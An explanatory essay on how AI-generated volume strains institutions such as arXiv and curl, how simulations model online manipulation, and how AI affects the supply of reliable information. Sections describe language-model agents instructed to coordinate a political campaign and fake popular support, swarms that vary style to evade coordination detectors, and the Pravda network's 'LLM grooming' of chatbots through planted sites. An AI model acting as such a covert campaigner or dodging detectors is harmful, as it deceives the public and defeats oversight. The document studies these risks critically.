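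Some of this growth is good science that AI has made quicker to do. But Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (quoted in Gault, 2026). Rejection rates have risen, and the number of papers held for closer review has risen faster (CERN Courier, 2026).

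arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year. It began by refusing computer science reviews and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. In January 2026 it started requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits unchecked AI output. Since 1 October, nobody can submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration.

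The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. A study described by The Next Web found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 277 papers in early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate of 1 in 2,828. If arXiv's submissions are similar, a check for invented references would still catch well under 1 percent of them.

The monthly limit is harder to get around because it replaces the effort that AI removed with another deterrent. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so an author who submits a bad paper gives up the chance to submit a better one that month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent. To find out whether the limit helped,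 arXiv would need to compare papers per author, moderators' hours and waiting times before and after the limit began.

### Cover letters, public comments and court filings

AI can also make submissions less informative. A 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye, which Narayanan gives three stars, examined 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short projects. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a reply by 3.56 percentage points, or 51 percent, which implies a rise from about 7 percent to 10.5 percent. But the link between how well a letter fitted the job and getting a reply weakened by 51 percent. A tailored letter was no longer evidence of effort, so employers gave more weight to work history. This is sensible, but it disadvantages people looking for their first job.

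The volume of public comments was a problem before language models. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many repeated the same text, so officials could group them and read one example. AI can word every comment differently, so officials would have to read each one to know whether it makes a new point. A useful comparison of comment periods before and after language models would count comments, distinct arguments, and the staff hours spent finding those arguments.

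Courts have fewer ways to protect themselves from overload. A judge who limited everyone to two motions a month would deny some people a fair hearing. Judges and opposing lawyers also have to look up the cases a filing cites, because AI tools have invented some. To measure the burden, researchers could compare filings per case, the share that fail an initial check, and the days until a ruling, separately for people with and without lawyers.

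### What to count

In an October 2026 talk, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quoted an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. That is about 9 cents to produce a finding and $36 to check it:

*cost ratio = cost to check a submission ÷ cost to produce and send it = $36 ÷ $0.09 ≈ 400*

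Contrast sells security software and has an interest in a large figure, and the 30 minutes is an assumption. The ratio is also of little use on its own, since an anonymous tip to a newspaper has always been quick to send and slow to verify. The important measures are how the ratio changes and how many people now find it worthwhile to submit something. An article for Data & Society describes a father and son who got a chatbot to write, in under five minutes, a complete physics-style paper with figures, references and instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

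Several indicators together give a more reliable account of overload, because each can mislead in a different way.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | Time the work of both senders and reviewers on a sample of submissions | Some useful submissions have always had a high ratio |
| Backlog | Count pending submissions and the days that genuine ones wait | It stays low if reviewers skim |
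| Valid share | Apply one fixed definition before and after | It can rise while the workload grows, as at curl |
| Wrongful rejections | Review a random sample of rejected submissions in full | They may be too rare for a small sample to find |
| Restricted access | Estimate how many genuine submissions a rule prevents | Submissions that nobody sends leave no record |

### When an institution stops accepting submissions

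curl did not accept vulnerability reports in July 2026, which made it the project's best month by the first four indicators. The project had no new reports waiting, spent almost no time on them and wrongly rejected none. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes maintainers who felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation. The rules for organisations that catalogue vulnerabilities require a response to some critical reports within 72 hours, but no emergency arose. Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything, but said he would be surprised if they had.

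Such a closure delays or loses genuine submissions. The delay from curl's 33-day closure can be roughly estimated. If curl would otherwise have received one report a day, and 15 percent of them described real vulnerabilities, it learned of five vulnerabilities an average of about 16 days late. That is about 80 extra days of exposure in total.

The estimate assumes that everyone who found a flaw in July reported it in August. But the August 8 edition of *Daniel's week* records only seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. That is about what a rate of one a day would produce with no backlog. Some people may have waited longer to report, and others may have turned to different projects, where Stenberg saw no slowdown. If some gave up, the flaws they found could stay unfixed for much longer than 33 days. However, rested maintainers may fix the next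 flaw faster, or stay with the project instead of quitting.

arXiv's rules restrict access more selectively. Before January 2026, a university email address was enough for a first submission. Needing an established author's endorsement is a small nuisance for a doctoral student and may be impossible for someone outside academia. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says that arXiv refused to make an exception even after they disclosed a disability and asked for accommodation. This is one person's account, but the number of such people won't appear in arXiv's rejection rate, because they never get as far as submitting.

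Avasthi (2026) objects to the monthly limit because it makes the amount of science arXiv publishes depend on how much time its moderators have. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from a question to a result in days, and the limit restricts that person as much as a spammer. The objection is fair, but without a limit, other people's genuine papers wait longer. In an invented example, if the limit made 200 good papers wait three weeks and saved 20,000 others half a day each, it would add 4,200 days of delay and remove 10,000. The limit would be harder to justify if many of the 200 papers never appeared, or if a few of them mattered much more than the rest.

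### How much AI can help

AI can also reduce the burden on reviewers and help people write submissions that deserve attention. By the time curl stopped paying for reports, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted ones that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In October, Stenberg (2026) said in *ignore the slop* that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, and that they were typically accurate. Many now include working code that triggers the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to prepare. Reporting these flaws, which were already in the software, makes curl's users safer, even if it exhausts the people who have to respond.

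The queue formula is also somewhat encouraging, because a little extra capacity helps most when a reviewer is close to the limit. At 9.5 submissions a day, a tool that lets the reviewer handle 11.5 instead of 10 cuts the average time from two days back to half a day. The tool could find duplicates, run the code in a report or summarize a report of several hundred lines in a paragraph, and leave all decisions to the reviewer. Stenberg complains about the length of AI-written reports even when they are correct.

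Letting AI reject submissions carries more risk. If a security team receives 1,000 reports, 50 of them genuine, and a tool rejects 90 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the genuine ones, the team has 140 left to read, and the genuine share rises from 5 to 32 percent. But the tool also rejects five reports of real vulnerabilities, and a random check of 200 of the 860 rejections would find only about one of them. That may be acceptable for minor bugs, but it plainly isn't for asylum claims.

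Such tools also need constant work, and volunteers who are already behind have little time for it. arXiv already uses one to flag suspicious papers, but its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that the hard part is testing and installing them, because they don't stay useful for long as AI improves and authors adapt.

AI benefits people who couldn't previously write well, but how much depends on what they are submitting. A clear report of a flaw in curl helps everyone who uses curl, while a better cover letter mostly moves one applicant ahead of another, an advantage that shrinks as more applicants use AI. The rules that institutions adopt to cope, such as requiring endorsements or preferring people with a track record, also tend to work against newcomers. Institutions can check for this by recording the number and share of first-time submitters they accept each month.

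## Simulating floods of content on social networks

The queue formula predicts a backlog from a few assumptions about arrivals and capacity. Social networks are harder to calculate because people pass on what they read, which changes what others see. Researchers therefore use an *agent-based model*, which simulates many people following rules so that the researcher can observe what happens to the whole group.

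An experiment on a real platform couldn't easily replace a simulation. Flooding a community with falsehoods to see whether it stopped functioning would be unethical. People in the treatment group would also share the falsehoods with friends in the control group, which would spoil the comparison. In a simulation, a researcher can run the same network twice, once with the flood and once without. However, the simulated users all follow the researcher's assumptions about how people behave.

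### How SimSoM works

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) describe SimSoM, a simulated social media platform from Indiana University, in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*. They started with a real follower network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from June 2017, each of which followed about 180 others and had shared at least one link to a low-quality news source. They then added about 500 "bad actors" to these authentic accounts, a number based on a rough estimate of how common bots were on Twitter.

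Every post has two scores between 0 and 1. *Quality* stands for things like accuracy and originality, and *appeal* is how tempting the post is to share. For posts from authentic accounts, the two scores are unrelated, and the formulas give an average quality of about 0.9 and an average appeal of about 0.17. Posts from bad actors always have a quality of 0.

The simulation repeats the following steps:

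1. An account either writes a new post or reshares one from its feed, with equal probability.
2. If it reshares, it chooses among the 15 most recent posts in its feed. The chance of choosing a post is proportional to appeal × engagement × recency. Engagement is how often the accounts it follows have shared the post, and recency falls as the post ages.
3. The post goes to the top of every follower's feed and pushes older posts out.
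4. The simulation stops when the average quality of the posts in authentic accounts' feeds has settled.

Suppose an account's feed holds 15 equally appealing and equally recent posts, each shared once. When the account reshares one, each post has a 7 percent chance of being chosen. If a bad actor has shared one of them 64 times, that post makes up 64 of the 78 shares, so its chance rises to 82 percent.

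The main outcome is *relative quality*, the average quality of posts in people's feeds divided by the average in the same network without bad actors. Quality doesn't affect sharing in this model, so authentic posts should have about the same average quality however much junk surrounds them. Relative quality is therefore roughly the share of posts in people's feeds that authentic accounts wrote. If it is 40 percent, bad actors wrote about 60 percent of the posts people see.

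### Three kinds of attack

Truong and colleagues varied three settings. *Infiltration* is the probability that any one authentic account follows any one bad actor. *Deception* is the probability that a bad actor's post has the maximum appeal. *Flooding* is the number of times a bad actor shares the same post, from 1 to 64.

| Attack | Infiltration | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | Under 50% |
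| Maximum flooding | 1% | Under 70% |
| Maximum deception | 1% | About 70% |
| Maximum flooding and deception | 1% | Under 70% |
| Maximum flooding | 10% | 40% |
| Maximum deception | 10% | 40% |
| Maximum flooding and deception | 10% | 30% |

Even at 1 percent infiltration, bad actors together reach almost everyone. With 500 bad actors, the average person follows five of them, and over 99 percent of people follow at least one. At 10 percent, the average person follows 50, more than a fifth of all the accounts they follow. Truong and colleagues write that bad actors can do great damage by getting "only a small fraction of the community" to follow them, but this is true only of each bad actor's own audience, not of their combined audience.

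Flooding has no effect in SimSoM without infiltration, but this is an assumption of the model, not a finding. People in the model see only what the accounts they follow have shared, so posts from an account with no followers never appear in anyone's feed. Real platforms increasingly recommend posts from accounts that users don't follow, and people can find a website through a search engine without following it. Truong and colleagues list both recommendations and search among their model's omissions.

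The table also doesn't show that volume matters less than infiltration, because SimSoM's flooding setting covers only repeated sharing of the same post. A campaign that used AI to run more accounts would show up as infiltration, since each person would follow 50 bad actors whether there were 5,000 at 1 percent infiltration or 500 at 10 percent. Truong and colleagues treat adding accounts and raising infiltration as equivalent. AI accounts could therefore produce the model's most damaging setting through numbers alone if each new account attracted as many followers as the last, but that is a big condition because it is hard to get people's attention.

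Surprisingly, bad actors who targeted accounts with many followers, or people who often share misinformation, did less damage to average quality than those who gained followers at random. The targeted posts were concentrated in the same feeds, where they competed with one another, and left other feeds fairly clean. But average quality across the network is the wrong measure for some campaigns. A campaign to keep 5,000 people in one district from voting, for example, could succeed without affecting most other users.

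### Misleading people with true results

SimSoM's bad actors post only worthless content. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulate a propagandist who misleads people using only genuine research. They based the propagandist on the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted independent studies that happened to favour smoking.

In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. The new treatment is in fact better and works, say, 55 percent of the time. Scientists who favour it test it on a few patients each round and share their results with colleagues. Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical, giving the new treatment, on average, a 25 percent chance of being better, and update their beliefs using results from some of the scientists.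 They also hear from a propagandist, who reads all the research and passes on only the results that make the new treatment look worse.

If the new treatment works either 55 or 45 percent of the time, Bayes' rule gives:

*odds after = odds before × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures)*

Suppose 20 scientists each treat ten patients, and 110 of the 200 treatments succeed. A policy maker who saw all the results would go from 25 percent to 95 percent sure that the new treatment is better. By chance, about a quarter of such small trials will have a success rate below 50 percent. The propagandist picks five of these weak trials, with 18 successes in 50 treatments, and sends them to a policy maker who has read five other trials, with 28 successes in 50. She has seen 46 successes and 54 failures in total, and her confidence that the new treatment is better falls to 6 percent.

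In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the correct conclusion while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. The policy makers believed only real results, so a true-or-false test of the kind that produces d′ would not detect the problem.

Larger studies are the best protection. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment has a 26 percent chance of succeeding in fewer than half of them. The chance falls to 13 percent with 100 patients and to less than 0.1 percent with 1,000, so the propagandist has almost no such results to share. Policy makers also do better when they consult more scientists.

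If each policy maker keeps listening to the same number of scientists, adding more scientists often makes policy makers' beliefs less accurate, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. AI could have this effect on a field by making small studies cheap, even if every study were honest.

Weatherall and colleagues also gave the propagandist a research budget. With enough money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist does best by running 1,000 studies of one patient each and publishing the 450 or so in which the new treatment failed. One study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new treatment. Well-meaning journalists can cause a milder version of the problem. When the researchers replaced the propagandist with a reporter who shared one result from each side every round, policy makers took longer to accept the better treatment.

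The model's weak point is its assumption that policy makers treat the propagandist's selection as an ordinary sample. A real official who received five studies from a tobacco company would probably wonder what the company had left out. The result applies best when people can't see that someone selected the studies, for example when hundreds of apparently unconnected accounts each share one real study.

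### Agents that run on language models

Since 2023, some researchers have replaced fixed rules with language models that read a simulated feed and decide what to write. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 50 such agents on a network. Ten were campaigners told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles drawn from real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

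The researchers told some campaigners only their goal, told others their goal and who their teammates were, and had others hold a private discussion every five rounds to settle on a strategy.

| Outcome | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reshares that boosted teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Reshares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
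| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

The AI campaigners boosted one another about as much when they were only told who was on their side as when they planned together. An operator might therefore need very little effort to make a group of AI accounts look like a popular movement. One agent explained that it was resharing a post because several teammates already had, and another reshare could widen the post's audience.

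The effect on everyone else is less certain. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times. With the goal-only campaigners, the hashtag's share of posts varied between runs by a standard deviation of 19 points, more than the rise from 42 to 54 percent. That share covers all posts, so it seems to include the campaigners' own. A fifth of the agents were campaigners, far more than on most real platforms. The researchers also point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it.

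Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) work on a much larger scale in *IO Factory*, with up to 100,000 agents. Their system keeps production, exposure and response apart. A campaign post counts for nothing until it appears in a simulated civilian's feed and the civilian encounters it. A language model then assesses the encounter, and a fixed rule decides whether the civilian's belief changes and by how much. The researchers run the same population again without the campaign and compare the two:

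*directional lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with the campaign − movement without it*

The run without the campaign does the job of a control group, because simulated opinions can also drift on their own.

This is a good way to keep records, but the lift isn't evidence of how persuasive a real campaign would be. The researchers choose the rule that turns exposure into belief, so a rule that assumes each exposure has a stronger effect will produce a larger lift from the same posts. Olejnik and colleagues say explicitly that they are not estimating real-world persuasion. Their simulation is more useful for studying earlier steps, such as how many civilians a campaign reaches under different feed designs.

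### Measuring false consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) worry about campaigns like these in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Their main concern is *synthetic consensus*, which City St George's, a London university with an author on the paper, describes as the illusion that "everyone is saying this".

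Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms they describe as possibilities. They acknowledge that a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. They think AI could remove some of the cost and speed limits that held back such operations.

They propose that platforms monitor traffic for signs of coordination and publish audited figures on bots, and that AI companies put their models through standard persuasion tests. An AI Influence Observatory, a network of independent groups, would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Researchers would also run simulated swarms on artificial networks to find out which ones the detectors miss.

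Persuasion tests won't detect synthetic consensus, because it comes from the number of apparent supporters and not from any one message. A more direct measure would compare what people think others believe with what others really believe:

*false consensus = estimated support − actual support*

Suppose 30 percent of a town wants to close a street to cars, and residents' average guess is 32 percent. Then 300 AI accounts join the town's online groups to argue for the closure, and the average guess rises to 50 percent. False consensus has grown from 2 points to 20, even if nobody has changed their mind about the street. Opponents may stop speaking up anyway, or the council may drop a planned survey because the answer seems obvious.

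Researchers also need to know how many independent opinions a person is really hearing. Schroeder and colleagues stress that crowds make good judgments only when their members judge independently. For *n* opinions whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard statistical formula gives:

*effective number of opinions = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]*

Fifty accounts with a correlation of 0.5 between them provide about as much information as two independent people. If one operator decides what all fifty say, the correlation is close to 1 and they provide about as much information as one person.

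Outsiders can't observe the correlation directly, so detectors look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade detection by varying their style and timing. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, however, the campaign agents wrote very similar posts. On a scale where identical texts score 1, pairs of campaign posts averaged about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents. But nobody had told the campaign agents to disguise themselves, so the result is weak evidence about what a careful operator could achieve.

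### Sensitivity to assumptions

Modellers can test how far a result depends on their assumptions by changing them one at a time. Truong and colleagues varied the length of the feed and the share of new posts, and their results held up. The comparison with an earlier version of their model, SimSoM, is less reassuring because the two versions give different results. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) reported that quality collapsed abruptly once infiltration reached about 1 percent. In the 2024 version, relative quality at that level is still about 70 percent, even if every post from a bad actor has maximum appeal.

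The two versions use different rules for sharing. In the 2019 version, an authentic post's appeal matches its quality, so people can tell good authentic posts from bad ones. In the 2024 version, appeal is unrelated to quality, so people can't tell them apart. Engagement and recency also affect sharing, but only in the 2024 version. It is hard to tell which change removed the collapse, so policy makers shouldn't treat 1 percent as a tipping point for real platforms.

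Matching past data supports a model less if the model could have matched almost any data. Lou and colleagues note that true and false stories were about equally popular in one set of Facebook data, while a large Twitter study found that false stories spread further. Their model can reproduce either pattern, depending on the levels of infiltration and deception they choose. An earlier paper from the group tried to explain the Facebook pattern without bots, but the group retracted it after finding an error in the analysis. The corrected model produced the pattern only when they added bots.

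*Calibration*, setting a model's inputs from real measurements, leaves modelers fewer choices. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) adapts SimSoM to study how quickly platforms remove illegal posts. It converts delays recorded in a European Union database of platforms' moderation decisions into a probability that a post survives each step. If removal takes 20 steps on average, that probability is 0.95. This makes one input realistic, but even a model with realistic inputs can give wrong answers if its rules for sharing are wrong.

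### Comparing a simulation with Facebook

Researchers can now check some simulation outputs too. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Meta's records to study 49 groups of deceptive accounts. Most used politics to make money, and some had political aims. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs counts how many people saw the content, not just how many shared or followed it.

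| | SimSoM at 1% infiltration | Facebook, June 2020 to February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People within reach | Over 99% follow a bad actor | 15% saw any of the content |
| Spread among people | Everyone is equally likely to follow a bad actor | 1% of users account for 55% of views |
| Spread among senders | Every bad actor is equally likely to gain followers | 3 of the 49 networks account for over 70% of people reached |
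| Weight in what people see | About 3% of the accounts a person follows | 0.3% of political views, among study participants who saw any |

The comparison is a little unfair because SimSoM represents a community of people who are unusually active and prone to sharing low-quality news. Meta's records also include only the networks it caught, in a period before generative AI was widely available. But the differences are large, and most of them suggest that the model overstates the average harm. SimSoM's results on targeting also suggest this, since junk does less damage to average quality when it is concentrated in a few feeds.

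In SimSoM, junk spreads when authentic accounts reshare it, and the Facebook data do support this part of the model. The three largest networks reached most of their audience because people with no connection to them reshared their posts.

### Whether simulated people respond like real ones

Because language models can make simulated people talk convincingly, researchers may be tempted to skip such comparisons. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) review this kind of simulation in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, later published as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. They criticise researchers for judging the simulations by whether the behaviour looks believable. Older agent-based models had the same problem, but readers could at least inspect their rules, such as SimSoM's one-line rule for sharing. Nobody can inspect a language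 model to find out why an agent reshared a post.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to check that a simulation's results are robust before basing scientific claims on them. An audit of a study like Orlando and colleagues' could repeat the simulation with several language models, reworded instructions and many more runs. If ordinary agents reshared more campaign posts with one model and fewer with another, the result would reflect the models rather than how people behave.

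The same doubt applies to safety tests. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts a significant shift in "human or model opinions" as successful persuasion, and part of its evidence comes from a language model playing a voter. The report places most of the tested models in a "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.

Simulated voters are cheap and don't get bored, but they may not respond as real voters would. They might be too easily persuaded, because companies train chatbots to be agreeable. They might also be harder to persuade than people, because their instructions tell them which candidate they prefer. Researchers would need to test the same arguments on people to find out which error occurs.

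A simulation also has to reproduce the differences in how people react. If every simulated reader reacted like the average one, the simulation would miss the split in the climate-message experiment, where repetition persuaded some people and put off others.

### Predictions that could fail

A simulation is more trustworthy if it correctly predicts something its makers didn't know when they built it. Researchers can test this with *held-out data*, which they set aside while adjusting the model. For example, they could fit a simulation to the first four months of the Facebook records, then check how well it predicts the number of people each network reached in the next four months and how concentrated the views were.

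Researchers should also compare the simulation's predictions with a much simpler forecast, such as assuming that this month will be the same as last month. Suppose the simulation predicts that 12 percent of users will see a campaign's posts, and the true figure is 15 percent. That is fairly close, but if last month's figure was 14 percent, the simple forecast was closer and the simulation added nothing.

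SimSoM implies that, for posts with between 10 and 1,000 reshares, doubling the reshares increases the number of people who see a post by about 74 percent if a bad actor wrote it, but only by about 47 percent if an authentic account did. A platform could check this prediction. Outside researchers can usually count reshares but not views, so a reliable measure of this relationship would help them estimate how many people saw a post.

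Predicting beliefs is harder, and testing those predictions needs a field experiment. The eight-week trial of a covertly persuasive chatbot would have been a demanding test of a simulation. A single open conversation had ten times the effect of the whole covert campaign, and more covert conversations didn't produce more change. Few simulations would be likely to predict both results, though almost any would predict that persuasion has some effect.

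Modellers cannot use that trial to test simulations based on language models trained after its publication, because the training data may include the trial's results. For future trials, they should publish their predictions before the results are in, including the size of each effect and how it varies between groups.

A simulation could pass tests of how well it predicts who sees what, but fail tests of how well it predicts changes in beliefs. Researchers could then still use it to estimate who sees what, and use experiments with real people to estimate the effect on beliefs.

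## Modelling the supply of reliable information

In SimSoM, authentic accounts keep posting good material however much junk surrounds them. In reality, somebody has to pay for much of that material. A local newspaper that reports on council meetings needs readers to visit its site. If chatbots use the newspaper's reports to answer those readers' questions, the newspaper may lose visits and stop sending reporters to the meetings. Persuasion tests and d′ wouldn't detect this loss of reporting, because nobody has believed anything false. Economists have begun to model it, and the results of two recent models differ on whether better AI helps.

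### When AI takes visitors and cuts costs

Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, models the web as a market:

1. Each potential creator has something to publish. Its quality is random, usually low and occasionally excellent.
2. Users choose among the available sources. They favour better ones, but personal taste also matters.
3. A creator publishes only if the expected revenue from visitors covers the cost.
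4. When AI arrives, some users ask a chatbot instead of visiting a source. The chatbot builds its answers from everything online. AI also makes publishing cheaper.

Krasowski's formula for the number of sources simplifies to:

*sources with AI = sources before AI × (1 − AI's share of users) ÷ (1 − cost reduction)*

If AI takes 20 percent of users and cuts costs by 10 percent, the number of sources falls from 100 to 89. The number grows only if AI cuts costs by a larger percentage than the share of users it takes.

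Quality can move the other way. Creators with the worst material are the first to give up when traffic falls, and the first to join when costs fall. The next table applies Krasowski's formulas to an invented web that has 100 sources before AI. (It uses γ = 4 for how rare excellent sources are and θ = 0.5 for how much personal taste matters.)

| AI's share of users | Cost reduction | Number of sources | Quality of what users read, including AI answers (1 before AI) |
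|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 95 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 50% | 190 | 0.83 |
| 20% | None | 80 | 1.18 |
| 20% | 50% | 160 | 1.11 |
| 50% | None | 50 | 3.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 4.04 |

Krasowski's main result is that weak AI lowers the quality of what people read, while AI above a certain quality threshold raises it beyond its pre-AI level. With a weak chatbot and cheap publishing, the number of sources nearly doubles but quality falls by 17 percent. With a strong chatbot, half the sources disappear and quality more than triples.

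Krasowski suggests that recent falls in activity on sites such as Wikipedia may be part of a temporary bad phase. But under the formulas, that phase is very short. In this example, with no cost reduction, it ends once AI has about 10 percent of users, or about 1 percent if there are 10,000 sources.

The optimism comes from an assumption that every extra source improves the chatbot's answers, however bad the source is. Under this assumption, a thousand careless pages on bleeding a radiator would make the chatbot better at explaining it. Krasowski acknowledges that this is unrealistic and hasn't yet fitted the model to data. The model also can't represent a large volume of false information, because its sources differ only in quality and none of them are false.

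### When information goes out of date and lies are cheap

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) starts from the fact that information loses value as it ages. For example, people can't learn what a council decided last night from last year's minutes. Producers must therefore keep adding new information, and they earn money only from the time people spend with them directly.

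In the model, λ is the share of time that goes to AI and platforms instead. A higher λ always reduces the supply of truthful information. The loss can also compound, because reporters build on others' findings, and each new report takes more work when there is less to build on.

With the values used for the paper's graphs, raising λ from 20 to 40 percent reduces the long-run stock of truthful information by 19 percent. Once λ passes about 50 percent, the stock shrinks to nothing. Just below that threshold, it could still hold steady at more than half its original level, so a slow decline would give little warning of the collapse. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose these values to draw a curve, so 50 percent isn't a forecast.

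AI also makes existing information easier to find and use. In one modelled example, people are better informed at first, but producers then supply less information, and people end up knowing less than they did before AI. A study conducted in the first year would measure only the initial gain.

The second half of the model adds falsehoods. A share *w* of readers can always recognise a lie and the rest never can. Making up a story costs a fraction *k* of what a true one costs. If both groups value information equally, then:

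*share of new information that is false = 1 − [w ÷ (1 − w) × k ÷ (1 − k)]^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))*

Here σ is how strongly people's reading time responds to the amount of new information. Producers gain nothing by lying as long as *w* + *k* is at least 1. If 60 percent of readers can recognise lies, producers start lying when a lie costs less than 40 percent as much as the truth. With σ at 0.5, the value used in the graphs, 59 percent of new information is false when a lie costs 30 percent as much as the truth, and 86 percent when it costs 20 percent as much.

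Real markets are unlikely to change so abruptly, because most readers catch some lies and miss others. The model also leaves out producers' reputations, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say might matter a great deal. They cite the German newspaper experiment, in which a trusted outlet gained readers' loyalty. But the formula is useful for showing that the false share depends on the cost of false stories relative to true ones. If AI halved both costs, the share wouldn't change. The danger is that AI lowers the cost of false stories more, because it can invent a council meeting very cheaply, while reporting on a real one still requires someone to attend.

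### Which model fits which information

The two models disagree about whether accurate AI is beneficial. In Krasowski's model, a better chatbot eventually makes up for the sources it drives out. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's, a chatbot's mistakes protect the supply of news because they give people a reason to keep visiting the original source.

Krasowski's model is more convincing for explanations about radiators than for reports of council meetings. A chatbot can keep using an explanation long after its writer has stopped writing, but it can't summarise a meeting that no reporter attended.

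Both models depend on how many visits AI diverts. Krasowski reviews studies that find ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The studies used countries with limited access to ChatGPT as a comparison. Views and edits on Wikipedia fell more for articles that overlapped with what ChatGPT could write. These comparisons are better evidence than a fall in traffic alone, which could have many causes. For news publishers, the decline so far is moderate, and researchers found no sign that AI was replacing editorial jobs.

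News executives expect worse. In a survey cited in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), they predicted that traffic from Google search would fall 43 percent over three years. A site that gets half its visitors from Google would then lose about 21 percent of all its visitors. By Krasowski's formula, costs would have to fall by the same percentage to keep the number of such sites steady.

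Blocking AI companies doesn't clearly help. One study in Krasowski's review links blocking their bots to lower total traffic for large publishers. Blocking can also make AI answers worse. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its articles, and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points out that companies that respect such limits may find good journalism harder to retrieve than less protected material.

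### AI text in training data

AI companies train new models partly on text from the web, which now includes the output of older models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this *model collapse*.

Chance explains much of why rare information disappears when models are trained on text written by earlier models. Suppose 1 in 100 human-written pages mentions an unusual disease, and a model that has learned this rate writes 100 new pages. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If that happens, a model trained only on those pages can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model trained only on its output.

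The model collapse result depends on discarding the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that adding each generation's output to the existing data largely avoids the problem. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data ten times multiplies the error by ten, while accumulating it keeps the error to at most 1.64 times its original level. Developers can also filter out poor text, so model collapse is now a weak reason to expect AI answers to deteriorate. But old human text covers only past events, so models still need new reporting to answer questions about current ones.

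A model can also learn a slanted view from fluent text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace state-coordinated media from training data to the answers of commercial chatbots in six studies. Chatbots described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. Solomon Messing, who worked on the study, has since found that newer models are much better at completing phrases from state media. This doesn't by itself show that state media influences their answers more, since newer models may memorise more text of every kind.

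### Planting stories for chatbots to find

The Pravda network appears to flood the web mainly to reach chatbots. Its pro-Russian websites copy material from state media and influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Sadeghi (2026), in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, cites a count of 182 domains publishing about 3.6 million articles a year, or nearly 10,000 a day, which is about a hundred times the output of DC Weekly. This tactic, known as *LLM grooming*, could work through training data or the web searches that chatbots run before answering. At least one developer has responded by removing the network's sites from its training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

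Sadeghi led the best-known audit of whether the tactic works, for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. It found that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of responses. An audit a month later, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the figure at 5 percent. Other audits found rates in between, including NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), one by the research group ISD, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

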